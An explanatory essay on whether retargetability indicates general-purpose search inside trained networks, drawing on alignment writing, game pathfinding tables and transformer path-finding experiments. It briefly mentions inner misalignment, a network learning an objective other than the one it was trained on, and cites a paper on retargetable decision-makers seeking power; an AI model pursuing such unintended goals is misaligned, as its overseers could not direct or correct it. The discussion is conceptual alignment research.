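# Retargetability Without Search, and Search Without Retargetability

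## What retargetability and general-purpose search mean

Retargetability is a term from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. A system is retargetable if a small change makes it pursue a different target about as competently as it pursued the old one. Some alignment researchers treat this property as the identifying feature of general-purpose search inside a trained neural network. General-purpose search is a process that can take almost any goal and return a plan for reaching it. The link is plausible because the search programs in computer science textbooks are easy to redirect, but it may not always hold, since some systems switch targets without searching at all and others search very well for only one thing.

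A traveller in a town with fifty bus stops could find the way with a route planner on a phone or with a printed table. The planner stores the street map, and when the traveller types in a stop, it compares possible routes and returns a short one. The table lists the next stop to walk to for every pair of current stop and destination, which makes 50 × 49 = 2,450 entries. By looking up one entry after another, the traveller can reach any stop in town. The traveller can easily change destination with either tool, by typing a new name into the phone or reading a different column of the table. But only the planner searches, because all the routes behind the table were compared before it was printed. Computer scientists call such advance work precomputation, and here it produces a goal-indexed lookup table, a stored list giving the next action for every pair of current state and target.

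A system can also search without being retargetable. An ambulance service might have a route planner whose programmers wrote the hospital's location into every part of the code. The planner compares routes, as the phone does, but changing a single setting won't make it plan routes to the railway station instead.

### How a search program finds a route

The standard route-finding algorithm is A*. It keeps a list of partial routes from the starting point and scores each one as g + h, where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. At each step, the program takes the partial route with the lowest score, extends it to every neighbouring junction, and adds the new routes to the list with their scores. Suppose one partial route has covered 3 km and ends 5 km from the destination in a straight line, while another has covered 2 km and ends 9 km away. The program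 extends the first route because its score is 8 and the other's is 11. It stops when the lowest-scoring route ends at the destination. If h never exceeds the true remaining distance, that route is a shortest one.

The estimate h is a heuristic: a cheap guess, used inside a search, at how promising a partial plan is. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, describes a general recipe for producing heuristics, problem relaxation. One drops some of the constraints, solves the easier problem and uses its solution to guide work on the full one. In a maze, dropping the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line becomes the heuristic. Since the program computes this length from the exit's coordinates, replacing the coordinates changes the stopping test and the heuristic together. (Wentworth thinks heuristics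 generally depend on the environment more than on the goal, which his critics dispute.)

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, so at the same street corner it can output "left" for the station and "right" for the hospital. The term doesn't specify how the policy chooses an action. It might compare routes before each turn, work more like the printed table, or do something else entirely.

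### Two definitions of search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function, which the system explicitly represents. Much of the later discussion starts from this definition. It describes the algorithm a system runs, so good behaviour alone can't show that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no optimization algorithm; its designer did the searching. Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

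Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, uses a closely related definition: search evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one, and a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. His central examples are A* and gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment that trains neural networks, and his counterexample is a thermostat. Unlike Hubinger and colleagues, Vendrov does not require an explicitly represented objective, so his definition is more permissive on this point. Both definitions use search in the structural sense, meaning a computation that generates or narrows down candidate plans at run time and selects among them by a criterion.

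Wentworth instead defined general-purpose search in a functional sense, by what it accomplishes. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. He chose this definition because he had found that many readers took "search" to mean what he calls babble and prune, generating whole candidate solutions and throwing out the bad ones. People mostly don't plan a trip to the grocery store that way. If their calendar is tight, they pick a free hour first and then choose a shop near where they will be. Evaluating consequences still matters, but as the way to check that the process works; in his words, "it's not really about the internal operations of the search process".

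If the printed table is scaled up to cover a fairly broad range of destinations, it meets the functional definition of search but not the structural one. Given a start and a goal, reading off entries in turn produces a complete plan that works, but nothing generates alternatives or scores them at run time. A commenter under Vendrov's post raised lookup tables as an objection to the functional definition, and Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That probably rules out a table for fifty bus stops, but it doesn't rule out one with billions of entries. Wentworth needs his separate argument, that training favours compact policies, to show that trained networks won't contain such tables.

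Vendrov raised another awkward case, Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations by computing the answer directly, without considering alternatives. He found it "quite strange" to call this a search algorithm. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, had the same objection to calling matrix inversion search, and preferred to keep the word for algorithms that evaluate proposals. Another commenter, TurnTrout, suggested "general-purpose planning" as a less misleading name. Wentworth kept "search" because he wanted readers to think of algorithms like A*, which he thought looked much less like babble and prune than people suppose.

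### Flint's robot, ball and tree

The term "retargetability" entered this discussion through Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), which proposes a definition of optimization as a physical process. In his account, an optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so if disturbed on the way. Builders and their materials form such a system. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

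Flint then calls such a system retargetable if a microscopic perturbation could give it a different set of target configurations while leaving it an optimizing system. A robot moving a vase to a chosen place is clearly retargetable, because altering a few key memory registers makes it take the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not, since no microscopic change will generally make it roll to a different spot. A tree is an intermediate case, because making it grow towards a form with differently shaped leaves would require a tiny edit to the genetic code in every one of its cells at once, which adds up to an enormous number of edits.

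This definition doesn't require search. The ball in its valley counts as an optimizing system, though it runs no algorithm. The robot's internals are unspecified except for the registers that hold its goal, so a robot controlled by a large enough lookup table would also qualify.

Wentworth's version of retargetability is simpler to apply. A general-purpose search process accepts a goal as input, so passing in a different goal retargets it. A*, for example, accepts any start and end point in a graph. The two versions are nearly the same for Flint's robot, because a goal input ends up in a memory register. They differ for a system with no goal input. An ordinary trained network may receive only a picture of its surroundings, yet someone with access to its internals might still find a small edit that redirects it.

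*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines retargetability formally, and very simple rules meet its definition. In one example, a rule takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as its parameter and chooses option A if the number is 1 and option B otherwise. Changing the number from 1 to any other changes the choice from A to B, so the rule is retargetable from A to B. The paper contrasts this with a "stubborn" rule that picks A whatever the parameter. The first rule is not a search, and the paper doesn't call it one. The paper is about which outcomes retargetable procedures tend to produce across their parameter settings.

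### Three parameters

To check whether a system is retargetable, we therefore need to specify which interventions are allowed, which range of targets they must reach, and how much competence must survive. A system is retargetable with respect to a set of interventions *I*, a set of targets *T* and a competence level *c* if, for every target in *T*, some intervention in *I* makes the system achieve that target at level *c* or better. Neither Flint nor Wentworth writes out this definition, but both set its parameters implicitly. Flint allows microscopic physical changes and requires only one new target set, while Wentworth allows only a new goal input and requires a fairly wide class of goals.

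Retargetability becomes trivial if any of the three is too loose. If an intervention may replace the whole program, everything is retargetable. If the range holds only two outcomes, the number-reading rule qualifies. If there is no standard of competence, so does a system that moves only roughly towards the new target. Limiting the interventions also stops them from supplying the plan. Someone who types "station" into a phone leaves the phone to find the route, whereas someone who pastes in a list of turns has already done the planning.

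A small program in Flint's essay illustrates the parameters. It finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. Starting from a guess x, it computes the slope 4x(x² − 2), moves x downhill by a thousandth of that slope, and repeats until the slope is almost zero. Changing the 2 inside the brackets to a 3 makes the program find the square root of 3, so editing a single character retargets it. But the range of targets is limited. If a number a replaces the 2, each step near the answer multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − 8a/1000. Once a exceeds 250, that factor is below −1, so the error grows with each step and the loop never settles unless someone also shrinks the step size.

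The code also computes the objective, (x² − 2)², on a separate line, but the update never uses the result. Although that line is the program's clearest statement of the target, editing it alone would not affect the updates.

### The two claims and what hangs on them

Two claims connect retargetability with search, and either can be false while the other is true. The sufficiency claim is that any retargetable system performs search, and the necessity claim is that any system that performs search is retargetable.

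The sufficiency claim has a respectable motive. In the discussion of *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a post about small networks whose computation matches gradient descent on one fixed measure of error, the commenter nostalgebraist objected that calling such a fixed process an optimizer is "vacuous", because for any program one can choose a function that is maximal when the program does whatever it does. Hubinger and colleagues had made a similar remark about bottle caps, which perfectly optimize the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Requiring that the objective be replaceable rules out such cases, and the post's author agreed that it made sense to think of an optimizer as a retargetable search process. The argument works against objectives that an observer reads into behaviour. It has less force against a program whose code visibly scores candidates, because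 the objective is then an identifiable part of the program, whether or not it can be replaced. The argument also gives no reason to think that everything with a replaceable target is searching, since a thermostat's target can be changed with a dial even though the thermostat does not search.

*Searching for Search* (2022), by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the clearest statement of why general-purpose search must be retargetable. It argues that the target of such a search must be an input, not part of the search process. In A*, that input is a coordinate, which the heuristic uses to measure distance. In Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs, it is the function that evaluates positions. The paper adds that even a system trained towards one target has a reason to keep its search retargetable if it breaks problems into subproblems with their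 own targets. Wentworth gives the same reason, using the example of planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. One subproblem is finding a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same procedure can be used for both.

Under the functional definition, retargetability is trivially necessary for general-purpose search, because a process that accepts any goal from a broad class will change course when given a new one. Its sufficiency is almost as trivial when the intervention is a new goal input, the range is broad, and the system returns working plans. Under the structural definition, either claim could be false.

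The practical stakes come from Wentworth's proposal to "Just Retarget the Search". In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) assumes that a future AI has an internal concept for whatever its designers want it to aim at, such as what the user intends, and that it has developed a retargetable internal search process. Researchers with good enough tools for reading networks would then locate both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. This would eliminate the inner alignment problem, which is the risk that a network learns an objective different from the one it was trained on. Researchers would still have to work out the right target. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly statement of his research programme, still ends with retargeting the search.

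In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic thought the assumption of retargetable search would "probably be false in the systems we care about", calling it a very specific claim about how intelligence works. The exchange also covered search processes that call themselves on subproblems and so have many targets at once. Wentworth's answer was to redirect only the outermost call and let the system set its own subgoals. If search doesn't require retargetability, a network may search capably without having a target that anyone can swap. And if a system can be retargetable without search, redirecting it successfully is poor evidence that anyone has found the search process.

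*Searching for Goals* tried the idea on a small scale and ran into the second difficulty. The experimenters trained a network of about five million weights to play Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. They first looked for goals in its activations, the values it computes as it runs, but found no more information about goals there than in the raw observations. Pushing the activations in the directions they had found did not make the agent pursue other goals. They then retrained copies of the network on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights were enough to match the retrained copy.

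So the agent was retargetable by one kind of intervention and apparently not by the other. The experimenters interpret this as "goal-conditioned reflexes" without retargetable long-range reasoning, though they inferred the absence of planning and did not test for it directly. The size of the intervention is also debatable. It changed only a thousandth of the weights, but those weights came from 50 million further steps of training on the new goal and may have contained much of the new skill.

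## A path table for game maps that reaches any destination

Most video games compute characters' routes across a map during play, using A* or a similar algorithm. *Ultra-Fast Optimal Pathfinding without Runtime Search* (Botea, 2011) instead computes the shortest routes between all pairs of places in advance and stores them in a form small enough to keep in memory. The result, which Botea called a compressed path database, is a lookup table indexed by goal, like the printed table of bus stops. On a large map, it covers more than 50,000 targets.

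### Building and reading the table

These game maps are grids of square tiles, some of them blocked, and a character can step from one tile to any free tile among its eight neighbours. To fill in the table, Botea's program runs Dijkstra's algorithm, which works like A* without a heuristic. Starting from one tile, it spreads outwards in order of distance until it has found a shortest path to every tile within reach. The program keeps only the first move of each path, so the run from a tile *n* produces a copy of the map in which every other tile *t* is labelled with the move to make from *n* to reach *t*. It then repeats this for every other starting tile.

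As with the bus-stop table, first moves are enough, because you can rebuild a whole route by looking up one move at a time. Each step shortens the remaining distance, so a character can't go round in circles.

For a map with 50,000 free tiles, the raw table covers 2.5 billion pairs and takes about 0.94 GB, since naming one of eight directions takes 3 bits. Botea shrinks it by using a regularity that earlier researchers had called path coherence. Places close to each other usually share a first move when the starting point is far away. A driver in Montreal probably leaves the current junction by the same street for every address in San Diego, and perhaps for every address in the United States. So the program cuts the map around *n* into rectangles within which all free tiles have the same first move, and stores each rectangle as two corners and that move. It begins with up to eight rectangles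 around *n*. If one of them contains different first moves, the program slices off the largest uniform strip along one side, or halves the rectangle if there is none, and repeats the process on the pieces.

At run time, the program checks the rectangles in the current tile's list in order until it finds the one that contains the target, then returns that rectangle's move. The largest rectangles come first because they are the most likely to contain a random target. If three rectangles cover 70%, 20% and 10% of the map, the average lookup takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4 checks.

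Going through a list is a search in the everyday sense, and later versions even use a method called binary search. But the items on the list are regions of the map, and only one of them contains the target. The program never compares two ways of getting there, so it doesn't search in the structural sense. (It may still count as an optimizer on a looser usage. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* declines to reserve the word "optimization" for systems that search.)

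### Speed and size

Botea tested the method on 120 maps from the role-playing game Baldur's Gate, ranging from 50 × 50 to 320 × 320 tiles, with 100 random start–target pairs on each. The advantage over A* grew with path length, and among paths of similar length the average speedup reached a factor of 700. A* could expand a hundred times as many tiles as the route contained, while the table program visited only the tiles on the route. The program's average number of rectangle checks per step was highest on the largest map, at 6.2. Building the table took about 40 minutes for that map and less than 8 minutes for any other.

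On the larger maps, Botea reports, the compressed table needs less than 1% of the memory of the uncompressed one. The exact share depends on how tightly one packs the data. The largest map has 51,586 free tiles, and its database has about five million rectangles. Stored as ordinary integers, they take up 100 MB, against 20 GB for the uncompressed table, or 0.5%. With both packed into as few bits as possible, the figures are 25 MB and about 2 GB, which is slightly over 1%. (Botea's uncompressed table stores two moves for every pair, one from each end, so it is about twice the size worked out above.)

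Later versions are smaller and faster. *Fast, Optimal Pathfinding with Compressed Path Databases* (Botea, 2012) describes Copa, a program that roughly halves the database by leaving out some of the rectangles that share one move. If the target lies in none of the remaining rectangles, that move must be the right one. Copa was a joint winner of the 2012 Grid-Based Path Planning Competition.

*Compressing Optimal Paths with Run Length Encoding* (Strasser, Botea and Harabor, 2015) replaced the rectangles with run-length encoding, a simpler scheme that records only where each run of identical symbols starts. For example, "aabbbaaa" becomes "a from position 1, b from 3, a from 6". The program numbers the tiles so that neighbours tend to get nearby numbers, writes out each tile's arrows in that order, and encodes the string. Finding the best numbering is computationally intractable in general,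 but simple rules of thumb work well. The table for a 137,000-tile map from Dragon Age: Origins shrank from over 9 GB to 49 MB, and looking up a move took about 58 nanoseconds.

*The Grid-Based Path Planning Competition* (Sturtevant, Traish and colleagues, 2015) reports on the 2014 competition, which one of these run-length tables entered. The organisers set 347,868 problems on 132 maps. The table was the fastest entry at returning complete shortest paths, averaging 0.145 milliseconds. The only program in the results that guaranteed shortest paths without precomputing anything, an entry from 2012, took 62.5 milliseconds, about 430 times as long. A program from 2013 was faster than either, but its paths were on average more than twice as long as necessary. The table needed 28 GB of storage and about eight days of precomputation for the whole set of maps.

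By the three-part definition of retargetability, such a table is about as retargetable as a system can be, and A* does no better on any of the three parts. The intervention is a new pair of coordinates, the range of targets includes every reachable tile, and every route is a shortest one.

### A ring of eight cells

A small example shows what the table can and can't do. A 3 × 3 grid with its centre walled off is a ring of eight cells. Number them clockwise from the top left, so that the top row is 1, 2, 3, the bottom row is 7, 6, 5, and cells 8 and 4 lie on either side of the wall. A walker moves up, down, left or right. Each cell has seven possible targets, so the table has 8 × 7 = 56 entries. Cells on opposite sides of the ring are four steps apart in both directions, and for these the table always stores the clockwise route. Nine of the entries are shown here, each giving the next cell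 to step to:

| Current cell | Target 3 | Target 5 | Target 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

A walker at cell 1 with target 3 steps to cell 2. If the target then changes to 7, the entries for 7 lead the walker through cells 1 and 8 to 7, the shortest route from cell 2. The ring's table also compresses well. From cell 1, targets 2 to 5 share one first move and targets 6 to 8 share the other, so two records replace seven entries.

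If the passage between cells 1 and 2 is blocked, the walker can still get from any cell to any other by going round the other way, but 16 of the 56 stored routes now run into a wall. Ten of these go clockwise, with one route of one step, two of two steps, three of three steps and four of four steps. Only 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 go anticlockwise, because the four-step routes all go clockwise. Ignoring the table for one step doesn't help much. If a walker going from 1 to 2 backs up to cell 8, the entry there points to 1 again.

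A* still solves all 56 problems after one edit to its map, the removal of a passage. Correcting the table requires changing 16 entries.

The blocked passage is a weaker test for search than it may seem, because an A* program that still has the old map will also walk into the wall. A* takes the map as an input and can use a new one as soon as it is supplied, whereas the table takes only a current position and a target. We can therefore distinguish the two systems by supplying a new map, but not by changing the target.

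Someone who prefers Wentworth's functional definition could reply that a "problem" includes the map, so a table for one map solves only a narrow family of problems and isn't general-purpose. That seems fair. But then general-purpose search requires competence across many maps, and successfully changing the target on one map is no evidence of that competence.

Botea's remedy for blocked paths uses search. If an obstacle appears on the stored path, the program searches online from the character's current position until it reaches any location on the path beyond the obstacle, then resumes lookups from there. On a large map, this detour may be short. In the ring, a walker going round the other way reaches the target before any other path cell beyond the blockage, so the search has to plan the whole remaining trip.

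*Path Planning with CPD Heuristics* (Bono, Gerevini and colleagues, 2019) combines table and search more closely, for maps on which the weights of some steps increase after the table is finished. A stored path may then no longer be the best one, but its old total weight can't exceed that of the best remaining route, because weights have only gone up. The old total is therefore a valid heuristic for A*. The character could still take the stored path, so the best route's weight can't exceed that path's new total. When the old and new totals are equal, the stored path must still be the best, and the program returns it without searching further. Otherwise, it keeps searching.

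Another option is to repair the table itself. Verzeletti, Botea and Zanella (2019) found in *Repairing Compressed Path Databases on Maps with Dynamic Changes* that when a single obstacle is added or removed, a repair often takes a small fraction of the computation needed for a complete rebuild. The repaired table gives shortest routes again until the map next changes.

### Whether the earlier search counts

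The system did search, but earlier, when it built the table. For the largest Baldur's Gate map, the program ran Dijkstra's algorithm 51,586 times, and Verzeletti and colleagues describe such tables as distilled from "repeated searches in a graph". It is less clear that this earlier search makes the running system a searcher.

Hubinger and colleagues would say the table does not search, just as they say a bottle cap does not. They write that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for every input separately, "will never be a mesa-optimizer", their term for a trained system that itself runs an optimization process. Deleting Dijkstra's algorithm and the map once the table is complete also changes none of the routes. If a surveyor had measured all the routes on foot and written down the same entries, the two tables would run identically, and it would be odd to say that only one of them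 searches.

The full table can switch targets because the precomputation covered all of them. The earlier search alone does not make it retargetable. If someone kept only the column for target 3 in the ring, its seven entries would still come from the same runs of Dijkstra's algorithm, but the table would no longer have a goal input that could send the walker anywhere else.

Many route-finding programs fall between the two extremes. They store some information in advance and search for the rest. One common method stores the distances from a few landmarks to every tile. The difference between two tiles' distances to a landmark never exceeds the distance between the tiles, so A* can use it as a heuristic. *Key-Interval A* (2026) describes a program that condenses a grid into stretches of open cells, then runs an A*-style search over them. Run-time search decreases from plain A* to these hybrids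 and falls to zero with the full table, but all of them accept any destination on the map, so retargetability can't be a measure of how much a system searches.

The reply is stronger if the system is taken to include the process that builds the table. A game studio that rebuilds its table every night from the latest map is running a slow planner, and the rebuilding process and the table together do search. But a researcher who examined the table during the day would find no search process in it to redirect. Someone who looks for search inside a trained network is in a similar position, because the network does not contain the process that trained it.

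Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights, but that doesn't make the finished network a searcher. If it did, every trained network would be one, including a network that only labels photographs, and there would be no point in asking whether a particular network searches. *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, a post from Conjecture, draws a more useful distinction. A direct optimizer works out an answer for each situation it meets, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. An amortised optimizer has learned a mapping from situations to answers, so the work of finding good answers is done in training and spread over all later uses. The path table is an extreme case of amortised optimization, since it stores every answer separately and has none for a map it wasn't built for. A network may generalise to situations it never met in training, though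 how far depends on what it has learned.

That training did a great deal of searching doesn't show that the network does none. The Conjecture post allows that the best way to produce the right answers may sometimes be to solve the problem directly, in which case training could create a direct optimizer inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of when this would pay. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend, and it costs *f*(*x*) of them to produce a network that can do *x* bits of searching of its own. The rest goes into tuning the network for *N* different situations, each of which needs its own policy. The optimization available in each situation is then

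(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and the ability to do 10 bits of search uses up 200 of that. With 10 situations, a network without search gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits in each, and one with search gets 800/10 + 10 = 90. With 100 situations, they get 10 and 18. They get the same amount at 20 situations. The model assumes that the situations have nothing in common, which is rarely true, and Hubinger and colleagues call many of its simplifications questionable. They also expect a penalty on running time to favour precomputation. If the model is roughly right, a network trained on a single game map gains little from developing its own search, even if its training covers every destination on that map, while a network that gets a new map in every game gains much more.

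## Transformers that memorise routes to many targets

Botea wrote a program to fill a table with routes. A neural network trained on example routes might store something similar in its weights, or it might learn to work routes out. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined this with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained the networks to write out paths through a fixed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. The trained networks accept any node as a target and, judging from their weights, choose each step by adding up entries from two stored tables.

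### Two tables added together

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Here, every token is the name of a node. Each training sequence gives the source, the target and then the whole path, so "s t s a b c t" describes a path from s to t through a, b and c. In a test, the network receives only "s t" and writes the path one node at a time. Any valid path counts as correct, whatever its length.

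Always moving to a neighbour that can reach the target is enough to solve this task. Someone with complete lists of the edges and of which nodes can reach which would never enter a dead end, so would not need to compare routes. Wang and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer can store both lists in its weights and follow the rule with arbitrarily small error.

Training might still produce something else. To find out, they analysed a simplified one-layer network. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens, and in the simplified network it always draws on the target token. The score of each possible next node *k* is then

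Wᴹ[current, *k*] + Wⱽ[target, *k*],

where Wᴹ and Wⱽ are tables of weights with a row and a column for every node. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Training reduces the loss, a measure of error that falls as the network gives more probability to the node that actually comes next in a training path.

Wang and colleagues derive how this changes each entry. If node *i* appears in the training paths but *k* never follows it, every training step pushes Wᴹ[*i*, *k*] down. If *k* follows *i* somewhere, training pushes the entry back up whenever it sinks too low. The same rule applies to Wⱽ, with the target in place of the current node. So Wᴹ comes to record the edges, and Wⱽ the nodes that appeared anywhere after the source on training paths to each target.

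Take a graph with five nodes and the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→5. The training set has one sequence for each edge, such as "1 2 1 2", and two longer ones, "1 4 1 3 4" and "3 5 3 4 5". The two tables then record the following:

| Node | Edges from it (Wᴹ) | Nodes seen on the way to it (Wⱽ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | none |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | none | 4, 5 |

For simplicity, let every recorded entry be 1 and every other entry 0. At node 1 with target 2, node 2 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and node 3 scores 1, so the network moves to 2. If we change the target to 4, node 3 scores 2 and nodes 2 and 4 score 1 each, so the network moves to 3 and then to 4.

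The network can also take the right step for a start and target that were never paired in training. No training path goes from node 2 to node 4, but node 3 is a neighbour of node 2 and appears in the list for target 4, so it gets a score of 2 and the network correctly chooses it. A goal-indexed lookup table would need a separate entry for that pair.

The trip from 2 to 5 fails because nodes 3, 4 and 5 tie with a score of 1 each, and only node 3 is a legal move. Node 3 scores 1 for being a neighbour of 2, while nodes 4 and 5 score 1 for being in the list for target 5. The training set contains the edge from 2 to 3 and a path from 3 to 5, but the list for target 5 leaves out 3 because 3 was the source of that path.

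### Where the tables run out

The experiments used random graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, with edges running only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered nodes. Wang and colleagues put about half of the connected pairs into the training set, with 20 random paths for each, and kept the other half for testing. Pairs joined by a single edge always went into the training set. The networks had between one and six layers and an embedding size of 120, so they represented each node as a list of 120 numbers.

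On graphs of 100 and 200 nodes, more than 95% of the test paths were valid. Accuracy was between 91% and 95% with 300 nodes and mostly between 80% and 90% with 400 or 500. Extra layers made little difference. Embedding size mattered more, because a network whose embedding size is smaller than the number of nodes can store only approximate versions of the two tables.

In the trained one-layer networks, nearly all attention went to the target token, as the simplified version assumes. The weights corresponding to Wᴹ closely matched the graph's edges. The weights corresponding to Wⱽ were high for nodes that had appeared on a training path to the target. Nodes that could reach the target but had never appeared on such a path had almost the same Wⱽ weights as nodes that could not reach it.

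This predicts which test questions should be hard. Wang and colleagues sort the source-target pairs by degree. A pair has degree 0 if the source has an entry in the target's list, and degree 1 if one of the source's neighbours does. At degree 2, the walker must take one step without guidance before it reaches a node with such a neighbour, and at degree 3 or more it must take at least two. In the five-node graph, the trip from 2 to 4 has degree 1 and the trip from 2 to 5 has degree 2. In most experiments, accuracy was much lower at degree 2 and above, even with six layers and six attention heads.

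Adding the missing entry by hand shows why training doesn't fill the gap. Two steps in the training paths lead towards target 5, from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5. With the scores used above, the network gives the right node a probability of e²/(e² + e + 3), or 56%, in both cases. If we add node 3 to the list for target 5, this drops to e²/(e² + 2e + 2), or 50%, because node 3 takes some of the probability at both steps, where it is never the next node. This raises the training loss, even though the entry is true and would repair the trip from 2 to 5.

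Wang and colleagues' general argument is that the loss is lowest when the network's probability for node *k*, given current node *i* and target *j*, equals the share of training steps with that current node and target that go to *k*. This explains the one-layer case well. It is less conclusive for deeper networks, which could favour node 3 only when the current node is 2 and the target is 5. That combination never occurs in training, so the change would neither raise nor lower the loss.

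These networks are clearly retargetable. Changing one token can set any node in the graph as the target, though how well the network reaches it depends on which paths were in the training set. The networks don't search in the structural sense, because they never generate a route and compare it with another. They might count as searching under Vendrov's looser definition, since they score every node and tend to pick the best, but a network that labels photographs also scores every label, and few people would call that a search.

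Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, tried to fill the gap by changing the loss. They trained their networks to predict the node two steps ahead as well as the next one, although in use the networks still produced one node at a time. The extra prediction uses another table, the transfer layer, which converts scores for the next node into scores for the one after it. Training stores edges in this table too.

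Suppose the five-node graph had two more nodes, 6 and 7, and the training set included the path 6, 7, 4, 5. At node 6 with target 5, the node two steps ahead is 4. If the network gives 4 too little probability, training raises the target-5 entry of every node with a recorded edge to 4. That includes node 3 as well as node 7, even though 3 isn't on the path. Node 3 then has its missing entry, and the network can produce a route from 2 to 5.

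The same adjustment also strengthens an edge from 6 to 3 that doesn't exist. In a test where Zhong and colleagues set the transfer layer to the true edges, such false edges stayed weak, averaging a weight of 0.16 against 1.90 for real ones. The newly learned entries for targets averaged 0.34, against 0.63 for those that appeared directly in training paths.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 100-node graphs, training on a tenth of the connected pairs plus all single edges. The table shows the percentage of valid paths. The enhanced version has a more complex transfer layer and receives the true next node as a hint during training.

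| Training | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next node only | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
| Two nodes, Meta's version | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
| Three nodes, enhanced | 93.6 | 89.7 | 72.8 | 45.2 |

The gains are partial and depend on the size of the network. With 300 nodes and an embedding size of 120, basic two-node training lowered degree-2 accuracy from 56% to 50%. With an embedding size of 320, it raised accuracy slightly, from 55.9% to 57.5%. These experiments improved the contents of the tables, but the networks still choose each step from stored scores. A network can therefore become competent at more targets without searching more.

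### Targets that no training route reached

An experiment in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) undermines the idea that testing a network on new targets might reveal whether it searches. That idea assumes that a network that doesn't search can reach a target only if training has shown it a route there. The experiment used a star-shaped graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central root. Given the name of a leaf, the node at the far end of a path, the network has to write the path from the root to that leaf.

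The first node after the root is the hard one to predict, because each later node is just the next one along the path. To find the first node from the edges alone, a network would have to look up the leaf's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on back to the root, all before writing anything. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expected such a chain of lookups to be extremely hard to learn. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length, and if training rewards only the final answer, an almost correct chain scores no better than a completely wrong one.

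The network trained on every edge of the graph, in both directions, and on the correct first node for 75% of the leaves. It was tested on the other 25%. Their paths shared no node with the training paths except the root, so training included the individual edges on these paths but never a route made from them. On graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes and paths of 6 to 10 steps, the network picked the first node for the held-out leaves with up to 100% accuracy. Mamba, a different type of network, also succeeded.

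The explanation seems to lie in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the nodes. In a plain lookup memory, these are arbitrary labels, and a separate table of weights records which labels go together. In what Noroozizadeh and colleagues call geometric memory, the positions of the embeddings hold this information, so nodes that are close in the graph have embeddings that are close together, even if the nodes never appeared in the same training example. In the trained networks, the researchers found that leaves were embedded closer to the first node of their own path than to the first nodes of other paths.

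With such an arrangement, one comparison replaces the chain of lookups. For example, three paths from the root might have first nodes that point at 0°, 120° and 240° from the centre of a circle, and a leaf might point at 125°. The cosine of the angle between two directions is a standard measure of how well they match. For this leaf, it is −0.57 with the first node at 0°, 0.996 with the one at 120° and −0.42 with the one at 240°. The network only has to choose the first node with the highest cosine.

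The geometric arrangement doesn't depend on practice at finding paths, since it also appeared in networks trained only on single edges. After a little further training on first nodes, those networks did well on unseen paths too. Shortage of space doesn't explain the arrangement either. By a theoretical estimate that the researchers cite, a layer of the size they used can store about 160,000 separate associations, more than their largest graphs required. On tiny graphs, gradient descent found a plain lookup table in two steps, while the geometric arrangement took about a hundred. For sparse graphs like the star, a lookup table takes at most about twice as much information to describe as the geometric arrangement, so a preference for compact solutions during training doesn't easily explain the result.

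Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave the question open but offer a partial explanation. Multiplying a graph's table of edges by itself gives the number of two-step routes between each pair of nodes, and further multiplications count longer routes. After many multiplications, a few broad patterns that capture the large-scale shape of the graph dominate the result. In very simple two-layer networks, the embeddings settle into those same patterns. The researchers conjecture that something similar happens in transformers, mixed with some ordinary lookup memory.

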